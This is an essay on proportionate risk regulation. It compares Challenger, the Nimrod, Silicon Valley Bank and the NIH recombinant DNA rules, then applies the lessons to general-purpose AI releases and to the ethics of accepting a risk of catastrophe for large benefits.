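Legislators had written proportionality into the rules that governed Silicon Valley Bank. A law that the US Congress passed in 2018 kept the strictest standards for the eight American banks that matter most to the global financial system, and "tailored" the requirements for other large banks. The idea is that a smaller bank would do less damage if it failed, so it should face lighter rules.

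Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5% annual interest. If the market rate rises to 4.5%, the bond will sell for only about $76. The bank still gets its $100 back if it can wait ten years. But if it owes depositors $92 and they all want their money now, it can't pay them. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the limit for deposit insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw it quickly. In March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

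Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". The bank's leaders had neglected basic risks, and its directors had not held them to account. He also blamed the Federal Reserve's supervisors, who had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

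The review also criticised the tailored rules, which had lowered the bank's requirements for capital, which absorbs losses, and liquidity, which a bank can quickly turn into cash. But according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the reviewers thought that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made the bank more resilient. Barr was firmer about the effect on supervisors, writing in a passage quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that a shift in supervisory policy had reduced standards and got in the way of effective supervision.

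Others think this lets the Federal Reserve off too lightly. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the reviewers should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises rather than the 2018 reform. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff. In the firm's reading, the inspector general blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only in the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

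All of these accounts come from interested parties. The Federal Reserve was explaining its own failure, under a vice chair who took office after the tailoring, and Davis Polk advises banks. Rising interest rates can't be the whole explanation, because they hit every American bank and most survived. Mismanagement explains why this bank failed, but regulators require capital and liquidity partly because some banks will be badly managed. So it seems fair to count tailoring as a contributing cause, though nobody knows whether the old rules would have saved the bank.

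Using size to measure risk is easier to criticise. Barr called the bank an outlier because of its concentrated business, its exposure to interest rates and its dependence on uninsured deposits. A threshold based on total assets measures none of these. It was also a poor guide to the wider consequences of the bank's failure, since the government protected all of its depositors, insured or not, to stop the panic from spreading.

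### A relaxation that held

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. One fear was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited some of these experiments and graded the rest by their estimated danger. The required containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory for the least dangerous experiments to a sealed one for the most dangerous. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

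In 1976 the estimates of danger were largely guesses, and the rules were deliberately set on the strict side. Scientists then tested the estimates. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which survived only briefly in their intestines. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that this strain was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic.

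NIH also funded a direct test of the worst fear. In a high-containment laboratory, researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Some forms of the combined DNA did infect mice when researchers injected them, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics correctly argued that the experiments had not covered every route to harm. Still, the researchers had tried to produce the harm under conditions where success would not have endangered anyone outside the laboratory, and they had mostly failed.

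NIH's director made the decisions on a committee's advice. The arrangement was not very independent, because NIH also funded the research and most of the early committee members were scientists. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, insisted on more outsiders on the committee before he approved the first major relaxation in December 1978, and NIH published proposed changes so that people could object to them.

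NIH loosened its guidelines in stages, for particular kinds of experiment. By the early 1980s most work with the weak *E. coli* strain needed only basic precautions, but NIH still required special review for experiments such as cloning the genes for deadly toxins. In 1982 the committee turned down a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary.

Tightening the NIH guidelines again would have been fairly simple. They were not a statute, so the NIH director could amend them without going to Congress, and NIH could cut off funds to an institution that ignored them. Research institutions also had local committees to review experiments, which gave NIH a way to apply new rules. The main gap was private industry, where companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines only voluntarily.

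### Comparing the four cases

| | Challenger | Nimrod | Silicon Valley Bank | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for relaxing | Tests of damaged rings, and earlier flights that had survived | 30 years of flying | The bank's size | Experiments that tried to cause the feared harm |
| Who decided | The manager of the booster project | The manufacturer and a ministry team, with an outside adviser | Congress and the Federal Reserve | The agency that funded the research, advised by a committee that came to include outsiders |
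| Treatment of warnings | Managers explained them one at a time and didn't pass them up | The safety case missed the danger despite earlier incidents | Supervisors found problems but didn't force the bank to fix them | Scientists tested the main fears, and critics could comment before each change |
| How to tighten again | Enforce the launch constraint, which its author could waive | Ground the fleet or redo the safety case | Write new rules, which takes months or years | Amend the guidelines |

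Independence doesn't neatly separate the good case from the bad ones, since NIH, the good case, had a conflict of interest and the Nimrod team had an independent adviser. Independence probably still helps, because a separate safety office at NASA might have asked why one manager was waiving his own constraint. But an independent adviser who shares everyone else's assumptions won't add much.

The cases differ more clearly in their evidence. NASA had some real tests, but it kept relying on them after a flight had contradicted the analysis. The Nimrod team relied on the absence of a disaster, and Congress relied on a measure only loosely related to the danger. NIH had results that bore directly on what people feared and could have confirmed those fears.

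The biologists also had an easier problem, because they could test the risk by feeding bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory. Nobody can safely test a bank run, and the only full test of a space shuttle was to fly it. Regulators of finance and spaceflight will often have to decide on worse evidence, so telling them to copy the biologists isn't enough.

The power to tighten a rule helps only if somebody can use it before the harm occurs. Under the 2018 law, the Federal Reserve could have imposed stricter requirements on a bank as large as Silicon Valley Bank. But it would have needed to start long before March 2023, since no rule-making procedure is fast enough to respond when customers withdraw $42 billion in a day. Marshall could have stopped a launch immediately, and its launch constraint was meant to do that, but routine waivers reduced the constraint to a formality.

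### What hindsight hides

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work backwards, so they find the warnings that came true. Suppose, for illustration, that managers receive 50 serious written warnings about 50 different parts, and one of those parts eventually destroys the vehicle. The inquiry will find a clear warning that managers failed to act on. But at the time, each warning had only a 1 in 50 chance of being the one that mattered. NASA required a waiver for every vital component without a backup, so a waiver was not in itself a sign of trouble.

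The Rogers Commission more or less acknowledged this when it wrote that the trend in ring damage was easy to recognise "in retrospect". The same is true of the link with temperature, because the Commission divided the flights at about 65°F after it knew that Challenger had launched in the cold. Analysts who search old data for a pattern and can choose the dividing line afterwards will usually find one.

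One way to correct for hindsight is to judge people only by limits they had set themselves. This rules out some of the criticism, including much of the argument about temperature. But even before the accident, people could see that the April 1985 erosion had exceeded NASA's own predicted maximum and that Marshall kept waiving a formal constraint.

Feynman's study of the engines helps with a different bias. By choosing a part that hadn't failed, he could show that standards had slipped there too and the boosters were not an isolated case. Slipping standards therefore often don't lead to disaster, at least for a while, which is one reason people tolerate them.

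The recombinant DNA case has the opposite bias, because it is known as a success. The experiments may never have been very dangerous, in which case almost any set of rules would have looked wise afterwards. It would also be inconsistent to praise NIH just because nothing terrible has happened since, when people reasoned the same way about the Nimrod. The better argument for relaxing the rules is the evidence NIH had at the time.

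Four cases from four fields can't show how often proportionate regimes become complacent. They also can't show how often regulators make the opposite mistake of keeping restrictions too long, because governments rarely appoint commissions to investigate it. If NIH had kept its 1976 rules for another twenty years, some medicines might have arrived later, and the patients who needed them would probably never have known about the delay.

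## What changes when the technology is general-purpose?

NIH could loosen its rules one kind of experiment at a time because each experiment had a stated purpose and a danger that scientists could name and try to produce. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, which weakens every step of the proportionality test. One customer may use it to summarise medical notes and another to look for flaws in a hospital's software.

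### What happens to the four steps

A drug company seeks approval to treat a named disease, and the regulator can refuse if the drug doesn't treat it. An AI company justifying a release can name medicine, education or scientific research, and some customer will probably do something useful in each. The legitimate aim step therefore excludes almost nothing. Asking the company to describe the aim narrowly helps less than usual, because an honest description would have to cover whatever people use the model for. A regulator could still count only the uses that the company has named and shown some evidence for.

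Suitability is hard to check when the harm is rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and a safeguard halves it. The safeguard would prevent one catastrophe every 2,000 years on average, so regulators couldn't tell from experience whether it works.

A short record can't show that the risk is low either, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights couldn't. Four years without a catastrophe would happen 96% of the time if the risk were 1% a year, and almost always if it were 0.01%. It would take about 3,000 years without one to be 95% confident that the annual risk was below 0.1%, and the models would have changed long before then. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, since four years without a catastrophe are evidence against a risk of 50% a year, but they are very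 weak evidence for distinguishing between the lower risks that matter here, such as 1% and 0.01%.

The necessity step runs into the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and controlling it is slow and expensive. A regulator looking for the least burdensome effective measure therefore can't show early on that even a mild one is needed, and later the mild ones no longer work.

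Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this dilemma more acute because developers lose much of their control on the day of release. Before then, they can still change the model or cancel its release. Afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), websites can take the model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made. Those copies are also easy to alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training.

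One answer is for developers to learn as much as possible about a model while they still control it. The Chinese company Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework that describes this process, so it has an interest in showing that companies can manage open releases. The order of the steps still makes sense, although the partners could only find dangers they thought to look for.

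Balancing goes wrong when companies count benefits for the whole technology but harm for a single release, as they often do. Suppose that 20 releases each bring £1 billion in benefits and £2 billion in expected harm. A company that compares the benefits of all 20 with the harm from its own release gets £20 billion against £2 billion, so the release appears justified. But harm is twice as large as benefit whether one counts a single release or all 20. The tank factory problem involves the same error, with the whole war in place of the whole technology.

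Opponents can make the reverse mistake by weighing the danger of all AI against the benefits of one modest update. Tse and colleagues avoid this mismatch in principle. They list general benefits of open models, such as reducing the concentration of the AI market, but say these don't settle whether a developer should release any particular frontier model. They want developers to compare the added risk with the added benefit.

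### What marginal risk was meant to fix

Marginal risk is how much one release adds to the existing risk. The idea entered the debate about open models because researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions from similar evidence. One study found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But people could already find that information on the internet, so the finding didn't show that the models had made anyone less safe.

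Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that anyone who claims a model is dangerous should establish six things:

- who would misuse it, how, and with what resources
- how large the risk is without open models
- what defences already exist
- what evidence there is that open models add to the risk
- how easily people could defend themselves against the addition
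- which assumptions the answer depends on, and how uncertain it is

They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete, though they stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because someone could adapt an open model to depict a particular woman, and people with no expertise could then run it on an ordinary computer. So the method isn't permissive in itself. It also has a sound purpose, because restricting a model that adds no danger burdens people without protecting anyone.

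In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should assess the risks of openness in this way. But regulators need more than this method provides. Kapoor and colleagues said that it can't decide a release on its own, because it can't weigh the added risk against the added benefits, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

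Their verdict on hacking also rested on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Borah reports in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* that the model turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system). Anthropic's previous flagship model had managed two. Anthropic gave access to roughly fifty suppliers of critical infrastructure instead of the public.

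Mythos is a closed model, so it doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding about open ones. Restricting access to Mythos could help keep the first assumption true by giving defenders the better tool. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. An assessor who relied on the 2024 finding for a model released in 2027 would be complacent, even though the finding was reasonable at the time.

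### How small steps add up

Baseline drift is a different problem, and it arises even if every assessment is accurate and up to date. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and each new release raises the current risk by 5%. The first release adds only 0.005 percentage points. The twentieth adds about 0.013, which still looks small. But after 20 releases the risk is

0.1% × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 0.27%

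People whose yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 now face a risk of about 1 in 377, even though assessors never approved an increase of more than 5% at a time.

The 20 marginal risks are calculated correctly and sum to the whole increase, but nobody is responsible for adding them up. If five companies made four releases each, every company could truthfully say that its releases had raised the risk by only about 22%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this use of existing models as the baseline "a slippery slope" and warns that it could lead to exponential growth in risk.

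Assessing each release by its marginal risk can also miss an increase in risk entirely. Suppose two companies each plan to release a model. Either release alone would raise the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the second would add nothing more. Each company can say that its release makes no difference because the other will go ahead anyway. Both go ahead, the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points, and neither accepts responsibility for the increase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that some developers' safety policies allow a version of this reasoning.

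One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment to estimate the risk if attackers didn't use large language models, then estimates how much the models add. If a regulator fixed the baseline at 0.1% and allowed the total to rise to 0.15%, the first eight releases in the example would pass and the ninth would not. The methodology applies less well to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no baseline without AI.

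A fixed ceiling can lead a regulator to refuse the ninth company's model even though it is no more dangerous than the eight before it and refusing it would avoid only a small part of the total risk. The company could fairly complain, as Bank Mellat did, that the state had singled it out for a risk that comparable firms also posed. It would be fairer to tighten the safeguards on all comparable models when the total risk gets near the ceiling. Companies can do this for models that run on their own servers but not for open weights that people have already downloaded, so a regulator has reason to leave more room below the ceiling when assessing an open release.

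Drift isn't inevitable either. If defenders used each new model to cut the risk by 5%, the total after 20 releases would be about 0.095%, slightly lower than at the start. Tse and colleagues allow for this by setting the threshold at the point where the danger outgrows society's capacity to absorb it. They also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

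But another part of their framework could reintroduce drift. It bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best current closed models, and calls for only light measures when a model is well below them. As the best models improve, increasingly dangerous models will count as "well below" them. The framework's fixed red lines protect against this, so they shouldn't move just because the frontier has.

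### Should rules apply to uses or to models?

If a general-purpose model has no bounded aim, a regulator could wait until somebody gives it one, and then regulate that use. The EU's AI Act mostly takes this approach, sorting uses of AI into four levels of risk with stricter rules for higher levels. But it also places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train.

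Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this extra category contradicts the rest of the law. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and he doubts that anyone can estimate either for a model that people might use in any industry. He considers computing power a poor substitute because some models that needed less of it are just as risky. He would regulate applications and weigh their benefits as a separate criterion. He discloses that CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the paper. His conclusion would suit companies that develop large models, though that doesn't make him wrong about computing power.

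The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the 2024 study of open models, give a different reason for not concentrating on models. In slides summarising their *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and advises governments to improve resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) and promote diffusion (the spread of AI through the economy). If they are right about the pace, regulators will have time to watch how people use AI and correct mistakes, which makes the Collingridge dilemma much less serious. According to a review in Jotwell, their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

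Their forecast is about how quickly AI changes society as a whole, and a particular danger could still arrive much faster. A hospital that needs years to adopt an AI system can be attacked by people who started using one last month, and the number of working exploits rose from two to 181 in one generation of models.

The first reason to regulate the model is that nobody can list its harms in advance, so a law that covers only listed uses will always miss some of them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* also argues that the model's developer, not the businesses that build on it, should estimate the risk of a single catastrophic event. This seems right, since a hospital that buys a note-taking system has neither the skills nor any reason to test whether the underlying model can attack a power grid.

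But the inability to list harms also limits model testing, because evaluators can only test for harms they have thought of. Regulating the model still provides a point of control when an unexpected harm appears. The developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it, and a regulator can order this without first finding every business that uses it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the AI Act's approach to systemic risk focuses too narrowly on the most advanced models. Harm can come from the way a model interacts with other models, platforms and institutions. When the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, the images could spread at once because Grok was built into the social network X. A threshold based on computing power would also miss a small system that critical infrastructure depends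 on. This is a good reason not to rely on model rules alone, though it applies less to hacking, where much of the danger comes from what the model can do.

### One model for doctors and hackers

A general-purpose model might be able to both write up medical consultations and break into computer systems, but the evidence for these two abilities is unequal. The Mythos results are evidence for hacking. For medicine, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that developers can adapt models for medical note-taking and that AI *could* speed up research into treatments for biological attacks.

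Rules about uses work well for the note-taking. The aim is limited to producing accurate notes. A hospital can compare them with doctors' notes, and would soon have a record of the errors from thousands of consultations. If the system makes too many, the hospital can stop using it. European law on medical devices already allows a manufacturer to justify some risks by showing that the benefits outweigh them. All four difficulties shrink once the technology is limited to one task.

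The same approach does little to stop the hacker. He won't apply for approval, and what he plans to do is already a crime. If a rule applied to the company that supplies the model, the company would have to distinguish his requests from a security engineer's, and as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, looking for flaws in software isn't necessarily misuse. Ebers notes a further gap in the AI Act, which doesn't apply to systems that people in the EU build to support hackers elsewhere.

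That leaves resilience, which here mostly means repairing software before anyone attacks it. Mythos found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The software's maintainers will have time to fix these flaws only if somebody delays or restricts the model's release, so in this case the policy Narayanan recommends depends on a decision about the model.

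Restricting the whole model would heavily burden doctors, who would have to wait because of a danger unrelated to medicine. With a closed model, the company can avoid most of this burden by serving hospitals and blocking requests for exploits. Users of an open model can remove such a block, so the regulator's choice is closer to all or nothing.

A possible middle course is to remove dangerous material from the data before training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful modification as defences developers add later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. The studies Tse and colleagues cite found no loss on unrelated tasks, so the medical notes might be as good as before. The security engineer would lose more, since she needs much of the same knowledge as the hacker. A hacker could still supply some of the missing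 information when he uses the model.

Restricting access also disadvantages people outside the chosen group. IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, an Indian analysis, describes unequal access to these capabilities and concludes that India needs to update or replace the old systems that run its critical infrastructure. A regulator assessing a restricted release should therefore count both the defenders and the attackers it leaves out. If attackers will have a comparable open model within a year, giving more defenders access before then may protect more people than keeping the group small, provided the model doesn't leak.

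## Can large benefits justify imposing a risk of catastrophe?

Better medical notes wouldn't justify much risk of a catastrophe. But some economists and philosophers think advanced AI could make people many times richer or cure most diseases, and they have tried to calculate how much risk those benefits would justify.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society that can use an AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use increases consumption per person at a rate g, but also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

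Whether this is a good gamble depends on how much people gain from being richer. Jones uses a standard utility function, which converts consumption c into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than that. The parameter γ, called risk aversion, determines how quickly extra money loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, another dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

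The society should keep using the AI as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side of the condition is the expected loss from running the AI for another year, and the right side is the extra growth. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

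If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6%, and the society should start. (Jones says he made up the risk figures.) As people get richer, their lives become more valuable compared with further consumption. When v reaches 10, the society should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
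|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

So the same society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only a one-in-25 chance if γ is 2. The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss starts at 12%, and the society should never switch the AI on, whether γ is 1 or 2. Experts disagree about the risk by much more than one percentage point.

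Jones also considers a one-off gamble, in which the society accepts a single risk of extinction and then enjoys the benefits if it survives. If U is total expected well-being over time, the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI)

He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and people would live for 100 years on average. The highest acceptable risks are then:

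| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2, because the average American's well-being is already 6 units and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would bring the average to 6.5 anyway, once Jones discounts the future. The society is therefore risking 6.5 units to get 7, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7.1%.

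The value of longer lives doesn't run into this ceiling. Jones describes reductions in ordinary mortality as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. That is why adding longer lives to 10% growth raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. The strongest case for accepting a large risk is therefore about medicine, and the promise of wealth adds fairly little.

Jones doesn't claim to know whether society should stop AI. He mostly prefers values of γ above 1, which are common in economics, but he also finds the results for lower values "unappealing" because they allow almost any risk in return for infinite consumption. That is a sensible reason to reject those values, but it means that a moral judgment about the gamble helps to choose γ, so γ can't independently support that judgment.

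People also differ in what they stand to gain. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5. At an annual risk of 2%, her expected loss is 5%, which is below the 10% growth, so she would want to use the AI, but the average American, whose expected loss is 12%, would not. A single decision about AI would therefore impose one person's preference on the other.

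Jones acknowledges that the model has no option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing and said a corrected version made a pause optimal in some cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) has since calculated that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, based on the value of about $10 million that American officials place on a life. That is more than the country produces per person in a year. So even if a society is right to accept a 1% risk that it can't reduce, it could be very wrong to accept the same risk when it could remove it for $1,000 per person.

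### Surgery for everyone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case for going ahead. He thinks building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

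His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

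(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom then allows for delay, during which researchers make AI safer but people keep dying of other causes. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose a year of safety work cuts the risk of a fatal launch by a tenth. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%, which is worth the 2.5% who die in the meantime. If it starts at 10%, the chance of success rises only from 90% to 91%, and waiting costs more than it gains. (The rate of safety progress here is invented.)

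In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is a few years at most. The best delay is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow, or when people care less about the distant future. Under many assumptions, he suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

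All of this depends on whose interests count. Bostrom adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only people who already exist and so leaves out the loss of every future generation that extinction would prevent from living. His earlier work found that including this loss could, in theory, justify very long delays.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, one reader complained that the calculation assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems" and would still be quoted in support of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance, which counts the interests of existing people, is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth examining separately. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly supporting acceleration,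 which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is himself one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom's reply is fair, and his title does mention existing people. But his simple calculation would be troubling even if no future generations were at stake, because an average doesn't show who gains and who loses. A scheme certain to kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years each to the other 3% would also increase average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think that increase made the scheme acceptable. Bostrom later considers models that give less weight to each additional year of life, which makes such extreme trades look worse.

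People of different ages would also disagree about the surgery. If it gave survivors 20 more years, someone with ten years left would gain on average as long as the risk of dying was below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it was below 25%. A heart patient can weigh the risk and decide for himself. Launching superintelligence is more like a surgeon operating on a whole town, without each person's consent, because the average patient would benefit.

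### Risks that people share

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to this kind of averaging. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk. Taken strictly, this right would rule out ordinary activities such as driving, so Hansson argues that a fair exchange of risks can override it. I may expose you to the danger of my driving because you may do the same to me, and we both benefit from being able to travel.

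Under Hansson's criterion, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to *her* advantage. A large gain to other people isn't enough. The fairness condition also means that a company can't justify the risk by giving her a trivial benefit, keeping the rest, and claiming that she is better off.

This criterion works well for roads, and it explains why it is wrong for a factory to poison its neighbours for the benefit of distant shareholders. It is harder to apply to AI because it doesn't specify how large the system is. A company could say that its model is part of technological progress as a whole, which has made nearly everyone better off. An elastic aim can be stretched in the same way. A regulator would do better to ask whether the exposed people benefit from the particular activity that endangers them.

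Fair exchange of risk also depends on repetition. A driver who imposes a risk on others one day bears someone else's the next, and the exchange continues after each accident. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to continue it.

### Before and after the harm

Contractualists also want to justify a risk to each person separately. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the standard statement of the view, T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, we compare the objections of individuals, so many small complaints don't add up to outweigh one large one.

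Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand or by the outcomes for those it ends up harming. Johann Frick illustrates the choice in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. A government can produce only one of two vaccines. The first will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

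The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, assuming that each would accept a very small risk of death to avoid the paralysis. But if the government chooses it, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die. If we judge by outcomes, each of them has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg, so the government should choose the first vaccine. Frick thinks we should judge by prospects, and that the government may choose the second.

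In his 1998 book, Scanlon held that a low probability of serious harm doesn't weaken someone's complaint about it. He thought probability matters because it affects how much care people have to take. His account still allows some dangerous activities, since avoiding every risk would place a heavy burden on everyone.

Judging a plan only by each person's prospects can justify too much. If doctors drew lots and killed the losers in experiments that saved many other people, everyone's chance of living a long life might improve. Frick therefore divides a plan into stages and asks whether each stage can be justified to everyone at the time. Once the doctors have drawn lots, they know whom they will kill, and that person can object. Giving children the second vaccine never requires anyone to kill a known victim.

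A company releasing an AI model doesn't choose a victim either, so the release could pass Frick's test. The test would count against the company if it later learned who was in danger and carried on.

### Nobody can opt out

The usual way to respect a person who might be harmed is to ask for her consent. A patient can refuse an operation, and a worker can in principle refuse a dangerous job, but nobody can decline exposure to a global catastrophe. Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block a technology for any reason, while requiring only a majority's would leave the people who refuse exposed to the risk anyway.

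A vote still has some value, because it gives the decision to people who bear the risk rather than to a company that profits from it. But voters in one country can't consent for people in another, and children and future generations have no vote. Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. That mostly restates the problem, because we would first have to know which risks are reasonable to accept.

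Courts can make a company compensate the victims of an ordinary accident, but not those of a catastrophe. If a disaster killed 100 million people and each life was valued at $10 million, the bill would be $1,000 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. No company or insurer could pay it, and many of the victims' families would be dead too. The threat of liability would also deter a company too little, because a bill for 1% of that amount would already bankrupt it.

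A company could pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At $100,000 each for a 1% risk of death, 100 million people would receive $10 trillion. That sum is a useful check on a company that claims the benefits are even larger. Economists often approve of a project if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the losers have little reason to care about this unless the winners actually pay.

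### A 1% risk in return for cures

Suppose a company in a country of 100 million people could launch an AI system immediately. There is a 1% chance that the launch will kill everyone in the country. Otherwise it will lead to cures that prevent 3 million early deaths over the next 30 years. Eighty million people welcome the plan and 20 million oppose it. Suppose also that the estimates are reliable, which avoids the question of who bears the burden of proof.

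Anyone who only counts expected deaths will favour the launch, because it would save almost 3 million people and kill one million. Jones's and Bostrom's calculations also support it. But 1% is a high risk to impose on the public. A person exposed to HSE's upper limit of tolerable risk for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would take about a century to accumulate a 1% risk.

Even those who count only deaths should first consider whether to delay the launch. If a year of safety work would halve the risk, waiting would prevent 500,000 expected deaths, while the diseases would kill about 100,000 people that year. Launching immediately would then be wrong, even though its benefits exceed its harms. In McMahan's terms, it would be proportionate but not necessary, a distinction that often matters more than the choice of moral theory.

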